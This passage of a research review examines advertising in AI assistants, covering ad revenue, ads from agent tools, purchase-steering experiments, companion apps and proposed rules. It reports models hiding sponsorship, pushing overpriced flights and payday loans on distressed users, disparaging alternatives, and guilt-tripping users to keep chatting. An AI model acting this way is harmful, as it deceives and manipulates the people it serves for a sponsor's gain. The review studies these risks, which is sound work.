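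Early sales figures for ChatGPT ads are unimpressive. Shops earned $0.89 from each visit through a ChatGPT ad and $2.45 from each visit through a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). To match the return on Google's ads, advertisers would have to pay about $0.26 per ChatGPT click, but one account had paid $1.72. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) similarly reported that ads attracted clicks at a reasonable rate but the problem came after the click.

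Timing may explain the gap. Many people ask ChatGPT for help while they are still exploring, whereas a Google search for a particular product often comes just before a purchase. If timing is the reason, sales soon after a click understate the effect of the ads, as same-day sales may have done for the cinema coupons. Poor matching could explain the gap equally well. Revenue per visit can't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't measure the ads' incremental effect, since some visitors would have bought anyway.

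### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the companies that refuse

Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. Google argues that these ads help people reach a relevant business at the moment they need it. Among shopping categories, the ads were concentrated in clothing and electronics, according to a count reported in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026). Google was more cautious about its Gemini app. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, questioned how ads fit with an assistant that people need to trust.

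Microsoft began putting ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, in 2023. It said at the time that it wanted to share the ad revenue with publishers whose work contributed to the answers. Microsoft's ads are separate from the rest of the response, according to a May 2026 comparison in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said that this would make recommendations more relevant, and that it wouldn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or trade union membership to target ads. At launch, it excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used Meta AI couldn't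 opt out.

Meta's system uses information from a conversation to target ads, but an ad may appear hours later in a different app, so the system is more like InMarket's audience lists than a coupon on a shopper's phone. Users may also find it harder to connect the ad with the conversation, because the two don't appear on the same screen.

Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, the promise covers sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and product placements users haven't asked for. In February 2026 Anthropic gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads can look for the cause, but one with ads has a reason to consider whether it could sell something. Anthropic also objected to ads separate from the answer,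 because they reward a company for keeping people in the chat. Anthropic's income comes mainly from subscriptions and business customers, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a huge free service would.

Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced ads in 2024. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was phasing them out because they might make users doubt its answers.

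*Advertising Will Change AI*, a post from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, argues, much as Anthropic does, that advertisers become a second customer with more money than the user. OpenAI replies that it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust above revenue. In March it reported that ads hadn't affected its own measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Those figures come from the first weeks, when ads were still rare.

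### Paid results that come through outside tools

Paid recommendations can still get into an answer when ads are kept below it. AI agents increasingly use outside tools to search and shop, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a tool returns a paid placement among its results, the model may include it in the answer without mentioning the payment.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for such ads in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising at 579 (0.57%) of the 101,363 tool servers they could open. They also examined 6,499 ads from the 226 servers that returned ads when queried. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination.

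The researchers also tested whether the ads changed with what the user wanted. They sent 171 tools the same query repeatedly, then changed either its topic or its intent, for example by asking to buy a product online. They scored the overlap between two sets of ads from 0 (no ads in common) to 1 (identical). Repeating the same query gave an overlap of 0.938. Changing the topic reduced the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent reduced it by 0.40. Some sellers already adjust their ads to signs that someone is ready to buy, although 45% of the tools did not adjust their ads to the topic.

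These ads are still rare, and Pouryousef and colleagues examined only the tools' results, so the number of ads that reached users is unknown. But they also found 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents and chat apps, several with names such as ChatWait, deadtime and WaitLine. The names suggest that OpenAI isn't the only company trying to sell ads shown while people wait for an answer.

### Assistants that speak first

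The most common form of unprompted contact is a daily briefing. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, which does research overnight and presents the results as cards in the morning. It uses past chats and, if the user agrees, email and a calendar, so its input could include an appointment such as "oncology, 10:15". OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers, who don't see ads. In December 2025 Google began testing CC, a similar briefing sent by email.

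In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked documents showing that Meta was training customised chatbots to send users follow-up messages unprompted. A bot could do this only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and if the user had sent at least five messages. It had to stop if its first follow-up got no reply. These rules based the timing on the user's past behaviour rather than on what the user was doing at that moment. The messages weren't ads, but Meta earns more from ads when people come back.

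Home speakers come closer to sensing a person's current situation. When Amazon introduced its newer voice assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025, it said the assistant might suggest leaving early because of traffic or mention that a gift the user wanted was on sale. Some Echo devices released later that year combine signals from cameras, microphones and other sensors, so Alexa+ can give a reminder when a particular person enters the room. Echo Show devices, which have screens, already display ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that he also saw an opportunity for advertising in conversations with Alexa+.

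Wearable devices can sense more. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera and microphones, and the wearer can ask Meta AI about whatever is in view. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Meta's new advertising policy could cover voice recordings and images that its AI analysed through the glasses. A question about a pair of shoes in a shop window might therefore influence an ad on Instagram that evening. The Friend pendant listens continuously and sends its wearer unprompted comments. Its maker launched it as a device that people buy, not as an advertising service. In 2025, Amazon agreed to buy Bee and Meta agreed to buy Limitless. Bee and Limitless both made wearables that record conversations, and both buyers have large advertising businesses.

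The table places the main products on the four steps described at the beginning.

| Product | Sensing | Inferring | Deciding when | Choosing the message | Paid messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads | Current chat, general location, sometimes memory | Topic and intent | After a question, if an ad is relevant | Relevance and bids | Deployed |
| Meta AI | Chats with the assistant | Interests | When the person uses Facebook or Instagram | Ad matched to interests | Deployed, outside the chat |
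| ChatGPT Pulse | Past chats, and calendar if connected | What may be useful that day | Every morning | Researched briefing | None at launch |
| Alexa+ | Requests, plus sensors on some devices | Plans, or who is in the room | When something changes, such as traffic or a price | Reminder or suggestion | On Echo Show screens; Jassy has discussed ads in conversations |
| Friend pendant | Continuous sound | What the wearer is doing | On its own initiative | Comment written by AI | None at launch |

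An assistant that detects a user's situation and sends a sponsored offer without being asked would combine features that already exist in separate products. No company described here has announced an assistant that times paid offers to a person's mood or tiredness.

Amazon's gift example comes closest to this. Alexa+ sends the message unprompted, and Amazon would profit from the purchase it promotes, even if no outside seller has paid for the promotion. But Alexa+ sends it when the price drops, which makes the offer better for the customer. Amazon would be doing something quite different if Alexa+ held the message until the customer came home tired.

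## Experiments on AI assistants that steer purchases

The early sales figures for ChatGPT's ads can't show whether the ads changed what people bought. To find out, researchers have to control what an assistant recommends and compare the choices people make. Several teams have done this, mostly with assistants that promote products inside their answers. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, so these experiments test what could happen if a company dropped that rule, or if paid results entered the answers through outside tools.

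### Steering people towards a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored, so the sponsored books should have suited readers as well as the others on average. Someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

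| Condition | How sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | At the top of each page of results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Promoted, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
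| Concealed persuasion | Promoted by a chatbot with instructions to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the rate only from 22.4% to 26.8%, which could be due to chance. The rate rose much more when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate with search placement, but those conditions differed in both the interface and the sales talk. Chat placement is a better baseline because only the chatbot's instructions differed, and persuasion raised the rate by about 34 percentage points over that baseline. Even this doesn't show that the persuasion worked because it was conversational. The search page had no sales talk, so we don't know how many readers would have followed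 equally biased written descriptions, or an enthusiastic bookseller.

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had three other AI models classify the book descriptions in about 1,200 conversations. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book lavishly, wrote 67 more words about it than about the other books, and often linked it to tastes the reader had mentioned. They described the others flatly or with caveats. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

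Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used different ones with readers who were already easy to persuade. If it holds up, a reviewer who checked only the sponsored recommendation would miss much of the persuasion. Chatbots told to hide their intent used these tactics less and persuaded fewer people.

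### Noticing the sales pitch

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

In the persuasion group, only 22.3% of people suspected the chatbot of pushing a book, and about 80% of those correctly identified which one. Multiplying the two figures gives the score of about 18%.

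The labels raised detection but didn't clearly protect people. In the labelled group, the score was still only 35.1%, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the chatbot would promote some products. Perhaps some people saw the labels but didn't count open promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice.

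The 5.7-point difference in choices between labelled and unlabelled persuasion was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. Based on the published standard errors, the result is consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points with labels to a slight rise. The comparison is also less reliable than the others because the researchers tested unlabelled persuasion in January 2026 and labelled persuasion in February, with different participants.

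A label can also fail because people don't see it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers, and had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals, drafting a cover letter and writing a story. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

About half of the people who got the link did not notice it, and only three or four clicked it. In each group with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One person who had asked for a story thought its mention of Marvel was simply relevant.

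People rated the version of the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version without ads. But when GPT-4o graded a smaller model's answers in an automated test, the answers with ads scored lower in every category. The two tests used different tasks and models, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on an AI grader to predict how people will react to ads. The human ratings are also uncertain, because only about 30 people used each version of the chatbot.

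Tang and colleagues found that people who got labelled ads trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. In the book experiment, labels had little effect on choices. These results may be compatible, because Tang and colleagues asked people about their inclinations, while Salvi and colleagues recorded what people chose. Someone may dislike a sponsored label and still take the book, especially if the chatbot has just explained why it suits them.

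People who wanted fewer ads mostly asked the chatbot to stop showing them instead of clicking the link. Ad settings kept on a separate page may therefore get little use, even from people who object to the ads.

### Redirected choices and extra sales

Salvi and colleagues also offered people one dollar in place of the book they had chosen. The catalogue's average price was $7.40, yet most people in every condition took the dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and chance could explain the differences between conditions. (The researchers later found that they couldn't send out the e-books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

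Suppose that 35% of people keep their book whatever the chatbot does. Out of 1,000 people, chat placement leads 268 to choose a sponsored book, and about 94 of them keep it. Persuasion leads 612 to choose one, and about 214 keep it. Sponsors gain 120 readers from persuasion, but other publishers lose 120, because 350 people keep a book in both cases.

These sales would be incremental for a sponsor, and worth paying for. A shop that sells every publisher's books would gain only the sponsors' fees. If the other publishers also paid for promotion, the sponsors might lose much of their gain, just as a cinema's coupons sold fewer tickets when its rival sent coupons too.

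The experiment can't rule out a small effect on total sales, since a change of a few percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of about 400. It also included only people who had agreed to choose a book, whereas an assistant that brings up a book during a conversation about something else might prompt an unplanned purchase.

Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign of real conviction, because people who had merely given in to the chatbot should have been more willing to take the dollar. But about two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that costs several times as much, so many of them may not have cared much which book they got. Such indifference would make them easy to steer, and it would also explain why steering them did not change how many took the money.

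The researchers then told people which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points with chat placement. It fell by 1.2 points with search, which could be chance. If 35% had kept their book, a fall of 5 points means about one in seven of them changed their minds.

The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, so apparently neither had made clear how the chatbot was influencing them. Some people may also have been reacting to learning that researchers had deceived them. But most people who had kept a book still wanted it. Shoppers outside an experiment rarely get such an explanation, so few would have a reason to reconsider.

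### When the sponsored product is a worse deal

The readers probably lost little by following the chatbot, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. A customer who bought a sponsored flight at twice the price would lose more. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would recommend such a flight to simulated customers.

In one experiment, 23 models acted as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged each model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

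Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Developers have since released newer models, and these rates vary too much to predict how those would behave.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To separate the influence of the customer's money from that of the commission, Wu and colleagues told the models both and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

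log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) / *w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ

Here, *c*ₙ and *c*ₛ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth, and *r* is the commission rate. The parameter α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, while β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's loss and the company's gain.

The formula measures the customer's loss as the price difference divided by their wealth. With flights at $600 and $1,300, this fraction is −0.14 for someone with $5,000 and −0.0035 for someone with $200,000. If β is positive, the model is therefore much less likely to recommend the expensive flight to the poorer customer.

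Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table*, which reproduced the experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points.

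The models in Wu and colleagues' test recommended the expensive flight less often to poorer customers, but they still recommended it about 21% of the time when the customer had only enough money for the cheaper one. Rich customers were not well served either, because they gain nothing from paying $700 more for a similar flight.

Wu and colleagues also had customers ask to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models suggested a sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time.

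The figures for concealment are less certain than those for recommendations, because another AI model judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. *Just Ask for a Table* used three AI judges to assess the same 1,000 replies. The rate of concealed sponsorship was about a third with two of OpenAI's models as judges, but only 5% with an open model. Estimates of how often the assistants recommended the sponsored flight also varied, from 47% to 71%, though such recommendations were common by all three estimates.

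In the most worrying test, the models were instructed to promote certain payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the simulated user described being in financial distress. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender 71% of the time. In the reproduction, the two OpenAI models named a lender or this type of loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 out of 1,000. Those counts could include warnings, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were.

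Given what the AI Act's guidelines say about predatory loans, a company that deployed such an assistant in the EU could be in serious legal trouble. But these tests don't show that distress triggered the recommendations. Showing that would require comparing them with the replies to someone who wanted a loan but had no money problems.

### A request that defeats the sponsor

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested four short additions that users could make to their messages to avoid sponsored flights. The most effective was a request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

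The title overstates the table's role, because the request also told the assistant how to choose. A request for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, worked nearly as well, with a rate of 2.4% in the open models. Telling the assistant to ignore instructions to favour sponsors reduced the rate to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1%.

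Users had more influence than the company's instructions did. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, whereas it was zero after the user asked for a table. Wu and colleagues found that similar instructions usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often.

The user's request works well for flights because most people want the cheapest one with a reasonable schedule. It would help less with a novel, where the best choice depends on taste and the assistant can bias the descriptions in the table. The assistant also can't list flights it hasn't been shown. And people have to think of asking, which they probably won't do if, like most of the book readers, they don't suspect the assistant of selling anything.

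The book experiment shows that people often follow a chatbot's push towards a product about as good as the alternatives, and the flight experiments show that models will push a product that is clearly worse value. None of these experiments shows what share of people would pay twice as much for a flight because an assistant recommended it, and that share could be much lower than 61%.

### Emotional pressure at the moment of goodbye

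None of these experiments varied when the assistant made its recommendation. A study of companion apps, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner, is more relevant to timing. Users sometimes say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a clear signal that the conversation is about to end.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user, hold 200 short chats with each of six apps and end each one by saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies to these goodbyes put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, while others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, never pressured the user to stay.

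The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly varied its reply. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
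| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The promise of one more thing multiplied the number of messages by nearly 16 (the paper's abstract gives "up to 14×"). As with the cinema coupons, the absolute difference was less dramatic than the ratio, at about three messages and less than a minute and a half. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

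Curiosity explains much of the effect of that reply. Enjoyment of the chat did not seem to be why people stayed. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. That result is weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every day for a year.

De Freitas and colleagues also showed the replies to another 1,137 people and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 74 for the reply in which the app pretended to grab the user's arm, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the promise of one more thing. The promise was the most effective reply, yet people said they were no more likely to quit over it than over a neutral goodbye. A company that dropped only the tactics users complained about would keep it, and a regulator that relied on complaints would probably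 miss it.

A shopping assistant could easily use the same trick by announcing one more offer as the user leaves. But the experiment measured messages and time, and involved no purchases. It also varied only the wording of a reply that always came just after the goodbye, so it can't show whether an offer works better at that moment than at another.

### Randomising the moment itself

Health researchers have a design for testing this, the micro-randomised trial. An ordinary trial assigns each person to a group once, but in a micro-randomised trial, software decides at random, at each of many moments, whether to send the person a message. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that such trials measure short-term responses, such as what a person does in the next half hour.

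A six-week trial with 44 adults tested HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. The app could contact each person up to five times a day, at times they had chosen, or up to 210 times over the trial. At each of these times, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to break up a period of sitting, or nothing. A fitness tracker then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

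The app adapted its suggestions to the person's situation. It also didn't interrupt people who were already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the data. The comparison had to leave out those moments, since people who are already walking take many steps without any suggestion. For the remaining moments, the basic calculation is simple:

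effect of a suggestion = average steps after a suggestion − average steps after no suggestion

The moments that got a suggestion were chosen at random, so differences in weather, mood or time of day should even out. Everybody contributes moments with and without a suggestion, so the comparison also doesn't depend on some people being fitter than others.

Over the whole trial, a suggestion added about 35 steps, or 14%, to an average of 253, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. At the start, it added 167 steps, or 66%. Suggestions to walk worked better, adding 271 steps at the start and 59 on average, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

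The trial's registration, *A Micro-Randomized Trial of HeartSteps, an mHealth Intervention for Increasing Physical Activity*, lists a declining effect among its hypotheses. If the effect declined in a straight line from 167 steps, an average of 35 would mean that it reached zero in about the fourth week. The benefit of messages also decreased with time in *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity*, a micro-randomised trial with 93 students.

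This should make us cautious about the 61.2% in the book experiment, which came from a single session of about 11 minutes. People may stop listening to an assistant that recommends something every day, or they may trust it more if its early suggestions turn out well. A trial would have to run for weeks or months to find out. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a planned follow-up to HeartSteps that would randomise suggestions for a year.

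The design can test wording as well as timing. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a plan for another trial, randomises three kinds of reminder at each mealtime and checks whether the person records the meal within two hours. It also tests whether the reminders lose their effect as people get used to them.

None of the studies reviewed here randomised when an AI assistant made a commercial suggestion. A company that owns both an assistant and a shop could easily run such a trial and might never publish the results.

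Suppose a food delivery company tested its assistant this way on people who had agreed to take part. On randomly chosen evenings, the assistant would offer them the same curry at the same price. These invented results show why the evenings without an offer matter.

| Kind of evening | Orders per 100 evenings with an offer | Orders per 100 evenings without one | Extra orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hard shift | 40 | 34 | 6 |
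| Ordinary evening | 18 | 10 | 8 |

A system trained to maximize the orders that follow its messages would send them after hard shifts. But most of those customers would have ordered anyway, and the offer produces more additional orders on ordinary evenings. A company that didn't know this might target tired people for no commercial benefit.

Such a trial would compare the same people at different times, which the cinema experiment did not do. Some uncertainty would remain because the company can't randomly assign hard shifts. For example, hard shifts might fall mostly at the end of the month, when people have less money.

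The trial would also have to account for lasting effects. If someone orders curry on Monday because of an offer, they may be less likely to order on Tuesday, when they get no message. Tuesday would then make a poor baseline, and the offer would look more effective than it was. The company could leave longer gaps between offers, or compare the total orders over a month of people who get offers with those of a group that never gets offers.

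### Setting the results beside coupon sales

The 61.2% rate is not directly comparable to the 5.2% of people who bought a cinema ticket after getting a 40% discount. As the table shows, the two figures measure very different things.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubé and colleagues | Cinema tickets | The day of the offer | No message | 5.2% and 0.5% |
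| Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored books chosen | One session | Chat without persuasion | 61.2% and 26.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Opinions of a chatbot | One session | Chat without ads | Higher ratings for GPT-4o with unlabelled ads |
| Wu and colleagues | Recommendations by models | One reply | Well-off and poor customers | 64.1% and 48.6% |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Messages after a goodbye | Up to ten minutes | Neutral goodbye | 3.60 and 0.23 |
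| HeartSteps | Steps walked | 30 minutes | Moments without a suggestion | 14% more |

People who got a cinema coupon were doing something else when it arrived, and they counted as buyers only if they spent their own money and gave up part of their Saturday. The readers had already set aside time to choose a book and would get it free, so their situation was more like that of the students who had to pick a wine for an imaginary dinner.

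In the book experiment, only the decision to turn down a dollar resembles a sale, and persuasion did not clearly change how many people did that. The coupon, by contrast, increased ticket sales. On the evidence so far, assistants are very good at changing which product people choose, but nobody has shown that they can get people to buy something when they weren't already shopping.

The studies also covered different periods. In follow-up models of cinema promotions, later days accounted for two thirds of the sales, while the book experiment ended within minutes. It would not have recorded a participant who took the dollar but remembered the chatbot's recommendation and bought the book a month later, or one who kept the book and never read it.

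Records of real conversations can't yet fill these gaps. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which people wanted help with a purchase, most of them about hotels or travel. The assistant suggested products, or places to buy them, in 52. In only 18 did the user send another message about the same purchase, and nobody reported buying anything or giving up on the purchase. People may well have booked a hotel without going back to tell the chatbot. (Tannenbaum's company sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, and an AI assistant classified the conversations without a human check.)

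Tannenbaum cites a much higher figure from a July 2026 survey of American adults, in which about 57.5% of AI users said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. That figure is easy to misread, because nearly the same share said that information from a chatbot had put them off a purchase.

These figures count people who have ever had the experience. If each shopping conversation independently has a probability *q* of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase in *m* conversations is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. If *q* is 2%, someone who has had 42 conversations has a 57% chance of having bought something. The survey is therefore compatible with assistants that rarely influence any particular purchase.

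A company that runs both an assistant and a shop could withhold some of the assistant's recommendations at random and compare what people later bought. This would directly measure how much the recommendations influence purchases.

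## Proposed rules for assistants that choose when to persuade

Lawmakers, campaigners and the advertising industry have proposed many rules for ads in AI assistants. Most cover what an ad contains or which data it uses, and few cover when it appears. Two invented cases show why rules about timing matter.

At 11:20 p.m., a woman asks the AI assistant in her earphones to set an alarm. Her voice is unsteady, and her calendar shows "Dr Osei, results" at four that afternoon. The assistant infers that she is upset. It sets the alarm, says that talking to someone might help, and suggests a $60-a-month therapy app whose maker pays the assistant's developer for every new subscriber.

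On another night, at the same hour, she is packing for a morning at the beach. A pharmacy on her way has paid for a mention, and the assistant tells her that the pharmacy has sunscreen for $9 instead of $14.

The assistant uses the same microphone, calendar and clock for both suggestions, so a rule that restricts only those inputs will apply equally to both.

### Separate consent for selling

In *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, Senator Mark Kelly's office describes a US bill that would limit companies' use of older people's conversations to target ads without clear consent. CIPPIC, the Canadian internet law clinic, would allow ads matched to the current conversation but require people to opt in before a company uses a profile of them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), the data rules in some state bills range from requiring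 companies to collect less data to banning them from using any user input for advertising.

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a trade group for advertising technology companies, prefers limits on data over a new consent requirement. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by its privacy counsel Jason Snyder, recommends using the least specific signal that makes an ad relevant, keeping advertising topics only briefly, and never turning sensitive conversations into lasting categories. It also recommends letting people stop a company from using their past chats for ads. Snyder compares what people tell a chatbot to email, and notes that Google moved away from using the content of Gmail messages to personalise ads.

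Distinguishing the current conversation from a stored profile works badly in the earphones case. Under CIPPIC's rule, the woman would probably have to opt in before the assistant used her calendar. But her unsteady voice is part of the current conversation, so an ad triggered by it might need no permission. To cover timing, the request for consent would have to be blunter, such as "May we use your voice, calendar and the time of day to decide when to offer you products?"

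Phone permission prompts are the closest precedent, and they partly support this proposal. Many people used them to refuse background location sharing, but the prompts did not protect those who agreed from seeing an ad at a bad moment. Similarly, somebody who says yes in March because she likes discounts would still hear about the therapy app in November.

That is the main weakness of consent here. Asking again at 11:20 p.m. would reveal what the assistant had noticed, which is also the drawback of asking at a clinic.

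A ban on selling data would not help her either, because the assistant's developer could itself choose the therapy ad without selling any data. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a federal proposal for such a ban, which covers health and location data people enter into AI systems.

### Moments when nothing is for sale

In January 2026, Senator Markey's office warned OpenAI and Anthropic that companies could suggest products "at heightened moments of emotional vulnerability". One response is to forbid selling at those moments, whatever the user has agreed to. Snyder reports that OpenAI's voluntary policy already keeps ads out of "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys", but thinks these terms need clearer definitions because so much depends on them.

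Utah has the closest thing to a law of this kind. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 2025, the supplier of a mental health chatbot may not use what a person tells the chatbot to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present the ad. The first restriction covers timing, and the law makes no exception for users who consent. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation.

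Whether the law would stop the therapy offer depends on what the earphones are for. The law covers a chatbot only if it holds conversations like those with a therapist and its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can help with mental health conditions. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that sets alarms and finds recipes, even if people confide in it.

The law also has gaps for the chatbots it does cover. It lets a supplier use a user's input to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself, so the supplier could offer its premium plan just after a user describes a panic attack. It also lets the chatbot recommend a specific licensed professional, and doesn't exclude professionals who pay for referrals. An app that connects people with licensed therapists would probably try to rely on that permission.

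A more general objection is that a company has to detect vulnerable moments to protect people in them, and software that does this well could also help advertisers target those moments. *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's guardrails as judging whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable. A rule could reduce the risk by letting the detector send the ad system only one instruction, to show no ad, and by requiring the company to delete the judgement afterwards. Deletion would also address a concern raised by Markey's office that a conversation about a crisis might influence ads in later, calmer conversations.

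The advertising industry also argues that digital health ads improve public health and equity, and the NAI published a collection of evidence for this in October 2026. The woman with the earphones might well benefit from therapy. But a protected moment stops only paid suggestions, so the assistant could still tell her about her clinic's advice line or a therapist who hasn't paid for the mention.

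The bans on geofenced ads near clinics offer limited support for this proposal. They show that a legislature can protect people in a particular situation without relying on their consent, but the bans have been enforced so little that nobody knows whether the ads stopped. A person's distress is also harder to verify than a clinic's location. A rule for assistants could use facts that are nearly as easy to check as location, for example by forbidding paid suggestions between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., or for 24 hours after a medical appointment in the user's calendar. Either rule would block the therapy offer without requiring anyone to judge the woman's mood. Both would also block many harmless offers, such as a sandwich offer after a routine dental visit.

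Kelly's bill contains a different rule about timing, which would require companies to take steps to prevent designs that pressure people to keep talking after they try to stop. The experiment with companion apps directly supports this rule, because the replies that kept people longest came just after they said goodbye.

### Keeping ads apart from answers

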